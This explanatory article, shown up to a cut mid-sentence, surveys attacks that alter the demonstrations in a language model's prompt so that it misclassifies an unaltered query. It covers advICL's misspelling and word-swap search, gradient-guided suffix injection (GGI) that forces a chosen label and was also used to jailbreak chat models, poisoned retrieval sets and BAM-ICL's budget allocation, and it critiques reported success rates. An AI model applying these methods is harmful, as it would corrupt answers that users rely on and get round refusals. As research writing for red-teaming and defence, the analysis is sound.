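# Attacks that alter the demonstrations in a prompt to change a language model's answer on an unaltered input

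## What does it mean to attack a model through the examples in its prompt?

In-context learning gives a language model a task without retraining it. The user writes a few worked examples, called demonstrations, into the prompt, adds a new input in the same format, called the query, and lets the model continue the text. The same model may sort film reviews in one prompt and encyclopedia articles in the next, so the demonstrations carry much of the information about which task to do, and anyone who can edit them has some influence over the answer. Since 2023, researchers have published a series of attacks that exploit this. The attacker alters the text of the demonstrations so that the model answers someone else's unaltered query incorrectly.

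### From prompt to prediction

A classification prompt consists of an instruction, N demonstrations and the query, in that order. Each demonstration is an input and its label, joined by a template of fixed wording. The query uses the same template with the label left blank. N is the number of shots, so a prompt with eight demonstrations is an 8-shot prompt.

Below is a 2-shot prompt for classifying sentiment. The wording around the sentences is the template that *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used for SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The sentences come from an example in *BAM-ICL* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

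```
Choose sentiment from Positive or Negative.

Review: I love this restaurant
Sentiment: Positive

Review: The food is terrible
Sentiment: Negative

Review: Delicious fish!
Sentiment:
```

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a score for coming next. After the final "Sentiment:" the experimenter looks up the scores of "Positive" and "Negative" and takes the higher one as the prediction, whatever else the model might have written. With I for the instruction, s for the template, (x₁, y₁) to (x_N, y_N) for the demonstrations and x for the query, the prediction is

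```
ŷ = the label c with the highest  f( c | I, s(x₁, y₁), …, s(x_N, y_N), s(x, _) )
```

where f is the model's score for a label word and the underscore marks the missing label. Each label has to correspond to one token for this to work. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Negative" into "Neg" and "ative", so Wang and colleagues put a space in front of the word, which turns it into a single token.

The model receives everything to the right of the bar as one string, so changing a letter in x₁ can shift the label scores for the query, just as changing a letter in the query can. The prediction flips when a wrong label's score exceeds the right label's.

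### Which part of the prompt changes

An attacker could target any part of the model or its prompt. If they controlled the weights, they could publish a doctored model. They could also rewrite the instruction or edit the query, as most older attacks on text classifiers do. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, then negative with 100% confidence when "Spotless" replaced "Perfect". Or the attacker could leave every sentence unchanged and swap the labels on the demonstrations. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) did this in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* to test whether models follow the examples in the prompt or the meanings that words like "positive" acquired in pretraining.

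The attacks covered here touch only the inputs of the demonstrations. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, spell the restriction out: the instruction, the label names, the order of the demonstrations and the query all stay fixed. In most of these attacks each demonstration also keeps the label it had. As an optimisation problem, in the version of Wang and colleagues, it looks like this:

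```
minimise over δ₁, …, δ_N:   f( y | I, s(x₁+δ₁, y₁), …, s(x_N+δ_N, y_N), s(x, _) )

subject to:                 sim(xᵢ, xᵢ+δᵢ) ≥ 0.8   for every i from 1 to N
```

Here y is the query's correct label, δᵢ is the edit to the i-th demonstration, and the plus sign means "with this edit made". The similarity measure compares two texts by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a separate sentence-encoding model computes from them. It equals 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The query x and the labels y₁ to y_N have no δ because the attack leaves them unchanged. The attack, advICL, edits the demonstrations by misspelling and swapping words.

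That objective is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as success. In *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning*, Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023) instead pick one label, say "positive", and search for edits that raise its probability for whatever query follows. Their edits are adversarial suffixes, tokens appended to the end of each demonstration's input, and the length of the suffix is the perturbation budget. Chu and colleagues limit how much each demonstration may change and also cap the total change, which lets an attacker change some demonstrations more than others.

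### Why the attacker has to search, and within limits

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly in whichever direction increases a classifier's error, but cannot do the same with text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that text is discrete and that an edited text has to preserve the meaning of the original. No word lies halfway between "plant" and "planet", for example. A gradient can suggest which replacement might work, but the attacker still has to insert a real word or token and run the model again to check.

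Morris and colleagues describe text attacks as combinatorial search. An attack needs a goal (a wrong label, or one chosen label), a set of allowed transformations such as synonym swaps, constraints that rule out bad edits, and a method for searching among the rest. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) defines the search space as every text that the transformations can produce and the constraints permit. For eight demonstrations of 20 words each, with five permitted replacements per word, this space contains 6¹⁶⁰ prompts, or roughly 10¹²⁴, because each of the 160 words has six options, counting no change. That is too many to try, so the attacks search greedily for good edits, one at a time. They can therefore fail even when a successful edit exists.

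The similarity limit has two purposes. It helps conceal the attack, since a person checking the prompt would notice a demonstration full of nonsense. It also keeps the attack distinct from label flipping. If the attacker could rewrite "I love this restaurant" as "I hate this restaurant" and keep the label Positive, the demonstration would be mislabelled, just as if the attacker had flipped the label of the original sentence.

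A threshold on embedding similarity does not fully prevent this, because a very small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning. Qiu and colleagues turn a sentence about a film from positive to negative by changing "can say" to "can't say", and update its label to match. They point out that some earlier attacks changed the task-relevant meaning of a demonstration but kept the old label. Such experiments cannot separate the effect of odd wording from the effect of wrong examples.

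A single similarity limit on the whole of a long prompt lets bad edits through, because one ruined sentence hardly changes the overall similarity. Wang and colleagues therefore apply the 0.8 limit to each demonstration separately.

### Who could edit the demonstrations, and what they would know

People rarely write new demonstrations for every query. They reuse a prompt, copy one from elsewhere, or let software pick examples from a stored collection, and each gives someone else a chance to edit the demonstrations. Zhou and colleagues consider a model publisher who adds suffixes to demonstrations on the system side, where the user never sees them. He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, consider an attacker who controls part of the dataset that supplies the demonstrations. Their example is a retrieval system, which looks up stored text and places it in the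 prompt. An attacker alters the stored reviews of one brand, and the answers about that brand get worse. NIST uses the general term "resource control" for the ability to modify documents or web pages that a model will take in at run time.

A publisher who distributes the model could tamper with its weights and would not need to attack through the prompt. A publisher of prompts or example sets who doesn't control the model fits the threat better, but may not have the access to the target model's gradients that Zhou and colleagues assume.

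How hard the attack is depends mostly on whether the attacker knows the query in advance and whether the model is open or closed. An attacker can read an open model's weights and compute gradients, but can see only a closed model's outputs.

| | Open model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| **Query known** | Gradients computed for that one query | Trial edits, judged by the label scores that come back: the main attack of Wang and colleagues |
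| **Query unknown** | Gradients used to force one answer whatever the query: Zhou and colleagues | Trial edits tested on sample queries: a second attack by Wang and colleagues. Or edits built on an open surrogate model: He and colleagues |

Assuming that the attacker knows the query is generous, because they must have the exact input before the model sees it and, for the objective above, its correct label. Results of this kind are best read as a worst case, showing how badly a prompt can fail when somebody tunes it against one particular input. An attacker who poisons a shared example set will not know the queries and may know little else. The attacker that He and colleagues describe does not know the test data, the model, the template or the number of shots.

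"Closed" also covers different levels of access. The attack of Wang and colleagues needs the scores of the label words, which a service that returns only its final answer does not supply. NIST calls attacks that use scores score-based and those that use only the final answer decision-based, and treats the decision-based setting as more restrictive. The labels that papers give their own attacks are not always reliable. Chu and colleagues call their attacker black-box, meaning without access to the model's internals, but their algorithm computes gradients both when it plans the edits and when it makes them. Unless those gradients come from a surrogate model, the attack belongs in the left-hand column.

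### Counting successes

Experiments usually report two accuracies. Clean accuracy is the share of queries that the model answers correctly with the original demonstrations, and attack accuracy is the share it answers correctly with the altered ones. The attack success rate (ASR) leaves out the queries that the model was getting wrong anyway:

```
ASR = (queries right before the attack and wrong after it) / (queries right before the attack)
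```

Wang and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, a small open model from 2023, on DBpedia, which involves sorting short encyclopedia articles into 14 categories such as Athlete, Plant or Film. The model classified 77.8% of articles correctly with eight unaltered demonstrations, but only 1.8% with altered ones. If every article it classified correctly after the attack was also classified correctly before, the attack success rate (ASR) is (77.8 − 1.8) / 77.8, or 97.7%. The published figure is 97.72%, and the small difference probably comes from averaging over five random draws of demonstrations.

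The 1.8% figure is the share of queries for which the attacker's search failed. The attacker knew each query and searched for a new set of edits against it, so no single poisoned prompt brought the model down to 1.8%.

ASR also doesn't show how accurate a model was before the attack. Vicuna-7B, a chat-tuned relative of LLaMA-7B, scored only 41.4% on DBpedia with eight clean demonstrations, and the attack reduced that to 1.6%. Its ASR was 96.14%, almost the same as LLaMA-7B's, though it started with little more than half as many correct answers.

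Other papers use ASR for other quantities. For jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to answer harmful requests, Zhou and colleagues define ASR as the share of requests that the model does not refuse, without comparing this to its behaviour before the attack. Chu and colleagues define it as the percentage of manipulated demonstrations that produce the malicious behaviour. For unknown queries, Wang and colleagues switch to the relative fall in average accuracy. That measure can be negative, and in one SST-2 test it was −8.14% because the altered demonstrations had improved the model's answers. ASR as defined above cannot be negative, because it does not count the wrong answers that an attack corrects.

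On a task with two equally common labels, a model that guesses at random or always gives the same answer scores about 50%, and its output carries no information about the query. A model that scores 0% still separates the two classes perfectly, so reversing its answers would give a perfect classifier. If errors fall equally on both labels, an accuracy of a gives 1 − H(a) bits of information per answer, where H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1−a) log₂(1−a). This is one bit at 0% or 100% accuracy and zero bits at 50%.

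Wei and colleagues found that flipping the labels in demonstrations could reverse some models' answers but only made others less accurate. They flipped every label and scored the models against the true ones, so a model that followed its demonstrations perfectly would get 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, well below chance, which means it had largely followed the flipped labels. The older GPT-3 models fell no lower than chance.

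Accuracy on each label can show whether a model is guessing or always giving the same answer, which overall accuracy cannot. Zhou and colleagues report that with eight altered demonstrations, LLaMA3.1-8b, a later open model from the same family as LLaMA-7B, was right on 100% of positive SST-2 reviews and 0% of negative ones, down from 97.4% and 81.0%. The model answered "positive" every time, as the attacker intended, which gives 50% overall accuracy on a balanced set. Wang and colleagues report only overall accuracy for their attack on unknown SST-2 queries, which reduced LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 93.65% to 55.30% with eight demonstrations. The model lost most of its ability to classify the reviews, but the overall figure does not show whether its answers became random or skewed toward one label.

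All of this assumes that the attacker uses one altered prompt for many queries. When the attacker makes new edits for each query, 0% accuracy no longer implies that the model is reversing its answers. On RTE, a true-or-false task about whether one sentence follows from another, Wang and colleagues' attack lowered LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 61.8% to 0.0% with eight demonstrations in the prompt. The model's original accuracy was not far above chance, so it may have gotten many queries right by only a small margin, in which case a small shift would have been enough to change each of those answers.

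## How do misspellings and word swaps in demonstrations flip a prediction?

Wang and colleagues' attack, advICL, finds its edits by trial and error. The attacker tries different changes to one word of one demonstration, reruns the model after each, and keeps the change that most lowers the score of the query's correct label. The method comes from *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018), which attacks ordinary text classifiers by editing the text they classify. Wang and colleagues kept nearly all of it but edited the demonstrations instead of the query.

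### The search, step by step

The attacker starts with a complete prompt, one query and the query's correct label y. They delete a word from the demonstrations, run the model on what remains and note how far the score of y falls. Then they restore the word and repeat the test with the next one. The size of the fall is the word's importance:

```
D(w) = f( y | prompt ) − f( y | prompt with w deleted )
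```

Next the attacker works down the list of words, starting with the largest D. For each word they generate several altered versions and run the model on each. Wang and colleagues list four types of edit, all of which TextBugger already had. This is what they do to the word "foolish", in an example from Li and colleagues:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Character insertion (here, a space) | f oolish |
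| Character deletion | folish |
| Character swap | fooilsh |
| Word swap | silly |

Wang and colleagues built advICL on the software library TextAttack, whose version of TextBugger has a fifth edit that replaces a letter with a lookalike. For word swaps, Li and colleagues took a word's five nearest neighbours in a table of word embeddings. They had to choose the table carefully, because in some tables "better" is the nearest neighbour of "worst".

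For each word, the attacker keeps the version that lowers the score of y most, provided that the edited demonstration stays above 0.8 cosine similarity to the original. That edit stays in the prompt while the attacker moves on to the next word, so the effects accumulate. The search succeeds as soon as another label scores higher than y, and fails if the attacker runs out of words first. The attacker may change each word only once, and may not edit the instruction or very common words such as "the".

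In the published pseudocode, the attacker gives up on the query at the first edit that breaks the similarity limit, but in the text, the attacker chooses among edits that stay within it. The pseudocode version would fail more often. The software settings also measure similarity by angle instead of cosine, but this hardly matters because 0.8 on the usual angular scale corresponds to 36 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.81.

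Both stages depend on the label scores. Deleting one word from a long prompt rarely changes the model's answer, so an attacker who saw only the answer would get the same result for almost every word and could not rank them. With the scores, the attacker can see that one deletion lowered the correct label's score by three points and another didn't change it. Ranking words this way is slow, because a prompt with a few encyclopedia articles in it takes around a hundred runs before the attacker makes a single edit. Wang and colleagues name the computing time as the method's main limitation.

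These scores depend on the query at the end of the prompt, so a different query changes how important each word is and which misspelling is most damaging.

### A footballer becomes an artist

Wang and colleagues print one successful attack on LLaMA-7B in full, from the DBpedia task. The query is a short biography of David Brightwell, an English footballer who played as a defender for Manchester City and several other clubs. With the original demonstrations, the model labels it Athlete, at 89%.

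The prompt has four demonstrations: a Romanian river (Nature), a plant from Madagascar (Plant), a frog (Animal) and a record by an American rock band (Album). None is about sport or has the label Athlete or Artist, so those two categories appear only in the instruction's list.

The attacker changes three words, or roughly 2% of the about 150 words in the four articles. The attacker changes one "River" to "Rievr" in the article about the river, alters the word "plant" in the article about the plant, and drops a letter from a guitarist's surname in the article about the record, making it "DRosa". The model now labels the footballer Artist, with a probability of 48%.

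The model is 48% confident in the wrong answer, much less than it was in the right one. The attack only needs some wrong label to score highest, which in a task with 14 categories can happen without the model being confident in any label. The edit to a musician's name may have led to the answer Artist, but the example can't establish this because the attacker made three changes together. The attacker chose them for their effect on the score of Athlete, without aiming at any other label.

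The older explanation of why misspellings work doesn't apply to language models like LLaMA either. The classifiers that Li and colleagues attacked looked up each word in a fixed dictionary, so they treated a misspelled word as "unknown" and lost the information it carried. LLaMA instead splits an unfamiliar string into smaller pieces that it knows. It therefore still receives "Rievr" as known pieces, and the word appears in an article unrelated to the footballer.

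### Why each demonstration has its own limit

TextBugger compares the whole edited text with the whole original. This is reasonable for a one-sentence film review, but in a prompt with eight demonstrations it can miss a large change to one of them. Suppose, as a simplification, that the embedding of a prompt were the sum of eight vectors of equal length, one for each demonstration, all at right angles to one another. If an attacker replaced one demonstration with unrelated nonsense, seven of the eight vectors would stay the same, and the cosine similarity between the old and new prompts would be 7/8, or 0.875. The new prompt would pass a threshold of 0.8, even though the replaced demonstration would score 0 if it were compared with the original demonstration on its own.

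Real demonstrations share a subject and style, so their vectors point in partly the same direction, which would make the similarity of the whole prompt even higher.

Wang and colleagues compared the two limits by attacking LLaMA-7B on SST-2, the film-review task, with eight demonstrations and all other settings equal. When the limit applied to the whole prompt, successful attacks had an average similarity of 0.93 to the original prompts. This is well above the minimum of 0.8, which suggests that the limit ruled out very little. When the limit applied to each demonstration, the average rose to 0.95. The edited prompts also became more fluent as measured by perplexity, which is lower when a language model assigns a text a higher probability. Perplexity fell from 18.35 to 16.53, and human annotators accepted 90% of the prompts instead of 74%. The comparison covers only the quality of the edits,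 so it does not show how many successful attacks the stricter limit prevents.

The same dilution can happen inside a single long demonstration. In RTE, a demonstration consists of a passage and a much shorter statement about it. Changing one word in the statement barely moves the combined embedding of the passage and statement, even if it changes what the statement claims. *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2024) includes an example from its own run of advICL. In one demonstration, the statement is that Slovenia has 5.5 million inhabitants, and the label is "false" because the passage gives the population as 2 million. When the attacker changes "million" to "billion", the model's answer to an unrelated query about a dispute over territorial waters switches from "true" to "false".

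In that case the label remains correct, because Slovenia doesn't have 5.5 billion inhabitants either. If the statement had been true, the same edit would have made its label wrong. People can miss such changes of meaning. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns that raters asked whether two sentences are "similar" may agree just because few words differ, and proposes asking them whether the meaning is preserved.

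### Results with eight demonstrations

Wang and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, released in 2019, and LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, both released in 2023. All are very small by 2026 standards. Besides DBpedia, SST-2 and RTE, they used TREC, in which the model sorts questions by the kind of answer required, such as a number, a person or a location. For each query, they drew the demonstrations at random from the training data, and they averaged the results over five draws. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the attack with eight demonstrations, followed by the ASR.

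| | DBpedia | RTE | TREC | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT2-XL** | 60.4 → 0.4 (ASR 99.4) | 57.8 → 1.4 (97.7) | 31.4 → 7.4 (76.1) | 62.6 → 11.2 (82.2) |
| **LLaMA-7B** | 77.8 → 1.8 (97.7) | 61.8 → 0.0 (100) | 58.4 → 5.4 (90.8) | 92.2 → 40.2 (56.4) |
| **Vicuna-7B** | 41.4 → 1.6 (96.1) | 68.2 → 0.6 (99.1) | 38.6 → 8.0 (79.4) | 82.8 → 27.4 (67.1) |

Every accuracy is a multiple of 0.2 points, which is what 100 queries with five draws each would produce. Differences of a few points between cells therefore mean little, but the attack clearly works better on some datasets than others. It almost never fails on DBpedia and RTE, while on TREC and SST-2 it fails for 9% to 44% of the queries that the model had been getting right.

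Text length may explain part of this. Yu and colleagues count an average of 96 words per example in RTE, 23 in SST-2 and 20 in TREC. DBpedia articles also seem to be longer than film reviews, judging by the printed example. Longer demonstrations give the attacker more words to try, and each edit uses less of the similarity allowance.

How well a model already does the task may also affect ASR. On SST-2, where the texts are equally long for all three models, ASR falls as clean accuracy rises, from 82% for GPT2-XL to 67% for Vicuna-7B and 56% for LLaMA-7B. If a model separates good reviews from bad ones by a wide margin, its predictions should be harder to flip. On TREC, though, LLaMA-7B has both the highest clean accuracy and the highest ASR. The table covers only three models and four datasets, which is too few to tell which explanation matters more.

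Ranjan, Sun and colleagues report a similar weakness. In *Fooling GPT with adversarial in-context examples for text classification*, they made slight, optimised changes to demonstrations and lowered performance by up to 50%.

### A second team gets much lower numbers

Yu and colleagues reran advICL in 2024 on LLaMA-2-7B, the successor to LLaMA-7B, again with eight demonstrations. This time the attacker could edit at most 15% of the text and, on RTE, only the short statement and not the passage, which they considered closer to a realistic attack.

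| | Wang and colleagues, LLaMA-7B | Yu and colleagues, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| **SST-2** | 56.4% | 33.6% |
| **TREC** | 90.8% | 18.7% |
| **RTE** | 100% | 14.3% |

Yu and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) as the relative fall in accuracy. The two columns should still be comparable, because there is no reason to run advICL on a query that the model already gets wrong. The gap between them is real, and it is very large on RTE.

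The 15% cap probably accounts for little of it. Wang and colleagues measured how much of the original wording remained in their successful attacks on LLaMA-7B, using BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences and gives identical texts 100. With eight demonstrations, the average was 92.6 on SST-2, 95.8 on RTE and 97.6 on TREC, so most of these attacks must have changed far less than 15% of the words.

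On RTE, the ban on editing passages is a more likely explanation, because it prevents the attacker from changing most of the text. It can't explain the result on TREC, which has no passages. That leaves the model and the wording of the prompt. LLaMA-2-7B was also more accurate before the attack, at 73.0% on RTE and 76.1% on TREC, compared with 61.8% and 58.4% for LLaMA-7B. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time in the two experiments, so the results show only that the attack reached a success rate near 100% in one particular setup. Under slightly different conditions, the same search on a closely related model failed for most queries.

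Yu and colleagues also tried advICL on prompts in which software had picked the demonstrations most similar to the query. Averaged over six datasets, the attack succeeded 28% to 31% of the time, depending on the software, compared with 24% for randomly drawn demonstrations. The researchers suggest that models rely too heavily on examples that resemble the query.

### What would random typos have done?

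Wang and colleagues compare advICL only with a version that has a similarity limit on the whole prompt, and they use that comparison to judge the quality of the edits. They do not test random edits, so their experiments show that altered demonstrations can flip an answer, but not how much of the effect comes from choosing the right words to alter.

Li and colleagues tested random word changes as a control for TextBugger in 2018. Changing a random 10% of the words in each text fooled three older kinds of classifier in 0.8% to 2.7% of cases. TextBugger fooled the same classifiers in 80% to 95% of cases, usually with fewer changes, so the choice of words clearly made the difference for those systems.

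The same may not hold for demonstrations, because small models are unstable under in-context learning even without an attack. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (2024) reports that the answers to a significant share of questions go from right to wrong when ordinary demonstrations are added to a prompt that had none, even if a retriever selected them for their similarity to the query. Qiu and colleagues (2026) found that edited demonstrations can substantially lower accuracy even if they remain correct examples of the task, especially in smaller models and on harder tasks. Some of the flips that Wang and colleagues count as successes might have happened with almost any change to the prompt.

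A fair control would also have to make as many attempts as the attack. An advICL search may run the model several hundred times on one query, and it succeeds if any one attempt flips the answer. Suppose a random handful of typos flipped a given answer 1% of the time. This rate is only an illustration, and the true rate for LLaMA-7B could be much lower or higher. An attacker who tried 300 independent handfuls would then succeed with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A control with one random attempt per query would succeed 1% of the time and make advICL look far better than random typos, even though 300 random attempts would do nearly as well. Without a control that matches the number of attempts, a high ASR could result from either an effective search or a model whose answers flip easily.

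This matters to anyone who wants to know whether ordinary typing errors put a prompt at risk, or whether ranking the words is worth the computing time. Someone worried about a determined attacker may not need to know, since the answer flips either way.

### One query and a shared prompt

To see what the results imply for a prompt that serves many queries, let E(x, δ) be 1 if the edits δ make the model misclassify query x, and 0 if they don't. There are two different quantities:

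```
edits tuned to each query:    average over x of  [ the largest E(x, δ) over all δ ]

one shared set of edits:      the largest, over all δ, of  [ the average of E(x, δ) over x ]
```

The experiments with advICL estimate the share of queries for which some set of typos in the demonstrations fools the model. The share that a single poisoned prompt would fool can never be larger and may be much smaller. If each of 100 queries had its own set of typos that fooled the model, and each set worked on that query alone, the first share would be 100% and the second 1%.

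Wang and colleagues found that edits tuned to one query often had much less effect on other queries, and sometimes none. They therefore built a second attack, Transferable-advICL, which tunes one set of edits against several queries.

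## How do gradients find edits that force a wrong label?

In both of their attacks, Wang and colleagues have to run the model on each edit to find out what it does. An attacker who can read the model's weights can use one backward pass to estimate how every possible replacement for a token would change the answer, then test the most promising ones by running the model. Zhou and colleagues use such estimates to make a model give one chosen answer whatever the query. Chu and colleagues also use gradients to decide how much to change each demonstration.

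### One backward pass scores the whole vocabulary

Zhou and colleagues first posted their attack, greedy gradient-guided injection (GGI), in 2023 and revised it in 2025. The attacker appends a separate suffix of one or two tokens to each demonstration's input. The suffixes printed in the paper include ordinary words such as "For", "Location", "NULL" and "Remove".

The attacker picks a target label y_T and a training query x_q with a different correct label. They then look for suffixes δ₁ to δ_N that minimise this loss:

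```
L = −log P( y_T | I, s(x₁+δ₁, y₁), …, s(x_N+δ_N, y_N), s(x_q, _) )
```

The loss is 0 if the model gives the target label a probability of 100%, 0.69 at 50%, and 4.6 at 1%.

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, and the loss varies smoothly with those embeddings, even though only some points in the embedding space belong to real tokens. Let a be the current suffix token, E(a) its embedding, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. Replacing a with another token v changes the loss by roughly

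```
L(v) − L(a)  ≈  g · ( E(v) − E(a) )
```

Since g is the same for every v, the attacker needs one backward pass and then one quick multiplication per token. Without the gradient, the attacker would have to run the full model for each token. LLaMA 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so testing every one-token suffix on each of four demonstrations would take about 512,000 runs, and the attacker would have to repeat them after each change.

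The estimate is older than in-context learning. HotFlip, a 2018 attack on text classifiers, used directional derivatives to find the character or word changes that most increase a classifier's loss, according to *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026).

The formula extends a straight line from the current token, which works for tiny steps, but switching to another token is usually a large step. Here is how it could mislead an attacker, with invented numbers:

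| Candidate suffix | Estimated change in loss | Actual change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| NULL | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Remove | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| film | +0.3 | +0.2 |

An attacker who relied on the gradient alone would choose "NULL" and gain very little. GGI therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then runs the model to choose among them.

### The search, round by round

Each round of GGI has five steps:

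1. The attacker runs the model on the current prompt and computes the gradient at every suffix position.
2. For each demonstration, they list the k tokens with the lowest estimated loss.
3. They draw b of those k tokens at random.
4. They run the model with each drawn token in place and keep the one that gives the lowest actual loss.
5. They insert the winning tokens into all N demonstrations and start the next round.

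With four demonstrations and 32 tokens drawn for each, for example, a round takes 128 test runs. Step 3 draws tokens at random because a search that always picks from the same shortlist can get stuck on suffixes that no single replacement improves.

The pseudocode tests every candidate against the previous round's prompt and then makes all the replacements at once. Two tokens that each lower the loss alone might raise it together, and no step checks for this. This may not matter much in practice, since the loss fell steadily in the run that Zhou and colleagues plot, on GPT2-XL with eight demonstrations.

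### Forcing the answer "positive"

The revised paper includes LLaMA3.1-8b, an open model from 2024. With four clean demonstrations, the model classified 91.6% of negative SST-2 reviews correctly. That fell to 8.2% after GGI added suffixes aimed at the answer "positive". The attack success rate (ASR) on negative reviews is therefore about 91%, assuming the model had already classified correctly every review it got right under attack.

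Zhou and colleagues trained the sentiment suffixes on only two queries and tested them on 1,000 others. Their result is therefore stronger than a similar figure for advICL, which tunes new edits to each query it attacks.

SST-2 cannot show whether the attacker controls *which* wrong answer the model gives, because a misclassified negative review can only be "positive". AG's News, a collection of news articles on four topics, is a better test. An earlier version of the paper reports results for LLaMA-7B with four demonstrations and the target "tech":

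| Correct topic | Accuracy before GGI | Accuracy after GGI |
|---|---|---|
| World | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Sports | 96.8% | 20.0% |
| Business | 66.6% | 0.0% |
| Tech | 49.0% | 98.0% |

Accuracy on technology articles doubled while accuracy on the other three topics collapsed, as would happen if the model answered "tech" nearly every time. The attack's published success rate was 82.8% on LLaMA-7B but only 14.1% on Vicuna-7B.

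For the sentiment tasks in the earlier version, most of these published ASRs match the share of *all* queries that the model answered "positive", including the positive reviews that it classified correctly. After an attack with typos, for example, LLaMA-13B still classified 92.8% of positive reviews and 92.8% of negative ones correctly. It therefore answered "positive" for 92.8% of one half of the queries and 7.2% of the other half, which averages 50%, matching the published ASR of 50.0%. An attack that did nothing would also score about 50% on this measure, so the accuracies for each label are a safer guide to an attack's effect.

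Zhou and colleagues also used GGI to get chat models to answer harmful requests that they would otherwise refuse.

### How much does the gradient add?

The earlier version also compares GGI with two methods that choose suffixes without using gradients. "Greedy" repeatedly picks the vocabulary token that lowers the loss most. "Square" changes a subset of the tokens, samples replacements for them and keeps the best. The table shows accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews with four demonstrations, so a lower number means a more successful attack. All five models date from 2019 to 2023.

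| | No attack | Square | Greedy | GGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT2-XL** | 49.4% | 4.2% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| **OPT-6.7B** | 93.8% | 72.2% | 39.0% | 2.0% |
| **Vicuna-7B** | 81.4% | 85.8% | 87.0% | 23.2% |
| **LLaMA-7B** | 91.9% | 58.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **LLaMA-13B** | 88.0% | 78.4% | 3.0% | 7.2% |

Using the gradient made the attack much more effective on Vicuna-7B and OPT-6.7B. On the two LLaMA models, greedy search without the gradient did as well or slightly better. So an attacker who can see only label probabilities may still find effective suffixes for some models, if they can run the model enough times. On AG's News, though, greedy search hardly affected LLaMA-7B, while GGI controlled most of its answers.

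The comparison doesn't show which method needs the least computation, because Zhou and colleagues plot progress by iteration, and one iteration of a gradient-free search may need far more model runs than one iteration of GGI.

### Why do typos look so weak here?

Zhou and colleagues also tested a character-level attack modelled on advICL. It barely affected LLaMA3.1-8b's answers to negative reviews. With four demonstrations, it reduced accuracy from 91.6% to 87.6%, while GGI reduced it to 8.2%. Yet the advICL paper had reported success rates above 90% on several tasks.

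Part of the explanation is that SST-2 was always hard for advICL. Wang and colleagues report that, with four demonstrations, its ASR on LLaMA-7B was 91% on DBpedia but only 44% on SST-2. The choice of measure also matters. The typos lowered LLaMA3.1-8b's accuracy from 90.4% to 81.1% averaged over both labels, and from 89.2% to 74.6% on positive reviews. Most of the errors they caused were therefore positive reviews labeled negative, the opposite of the error GGI was trying to produce.

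That still leaves a large gap, and the appendix describes two differences that could explain some of it. The baseline makes only one kind of edit, replacing a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard, whereas advICL can make four kinds. The baseline also seems to use the same altered demonstrations for every query, which is a much harder task than advICL's.

The appendix does not explicitly state that the typos were shared. It reports that the baseline used adversarial examples for the same demonstrations as GGI, which suggests a fixed set, but it also describes drawing random demonstrations for each test query and averaging over five repetitions. Unlike a suffix, a misspelling of "film" can't be reused in a sentence that doesn't contain that word.

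In the earlier version's main table, 119 of the 120 SST-2 accuracies under attack are multiples of 0.2 points. If the 1,000 test queries contain 500 reviews of each label, accuracy in a single run is always a multiple of 0.2, while an average of five runs can be any multiple of 0.04. The reported accuracies therefore look like single runs, which fits one fixed set of demonstrations better than five random draws but doesn't prove it.

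Sharing the edits can't be the whole explanation, because the second attack by Wang and colleagues also shares them, and with eight demonstrations it brought LLaMA-7B close to chance on SST-2. The model may matter as well. In the earlier version, keyboard typos in eight demonstrations cut LLaMA-7B's accuracy on negative reviews from 92.4% to 8.8%, almost as far as GGI did, but cut Vicuna-7B's only from 82.6% to 80.6%.

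The baseline result therefore shows that one restricted kind of typo works poorly as a shared, targeted attack on LLaMA3.1-8b. It is not evidence that the full advICL would fail on that model, because Zhou and colleagues did not test all four types of edit, tuned to each query.

### Dividing a budget among the demonstrations

GGI allows every demonstration a suffix of the same length. This may be wasteful if the model is more sensitive to changes in some demonstrations than in others. BAM-ICL, an attack that Chu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, learns how to divide a total perturbation budget among the demonstrations.

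BAM-ICL also restricts the attacker to editing only the latest demonstration as the demonstrations arrive one at a time. An attacker who uses up the budget on the first demonstration has none left when a more useful one arrives. BAM-ICL therefore has an offline stage that plans how to divide the budget and an online stage that carries out the plan.

In the offline stage, the attacker collects demonstrations like those they expect to encounter and puts them in a prompt with a query. They add a small vector δᵢ to the embedding eᵢ of each demonstration and adjust the vectors together by projected gradient descent. In each step, they move the vectors in the direction that most increases the loss on the query's correct answer. If the combined change then exceeds the budget, they shrink it to fit.

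After the last step, the attacker measures how far each demonstration has moved relative to the length of its embedding, and converts the results into shares:

```
γᵢ = ( ‖δᵢ‖ / ‖eᵢ‖ )  /  ( ‖δ₁‖/‖e₁‖ + … + ‖δ_N‖/‖e_N‖ )

εᵢ = γᵢ · ε
```

The double bars mean the length of a vector, ε is the total budget, and εᵢ is the limit for demonstration i. Here is the calculation for three demonstrations, with invented lengths and a total budget of 0.6:

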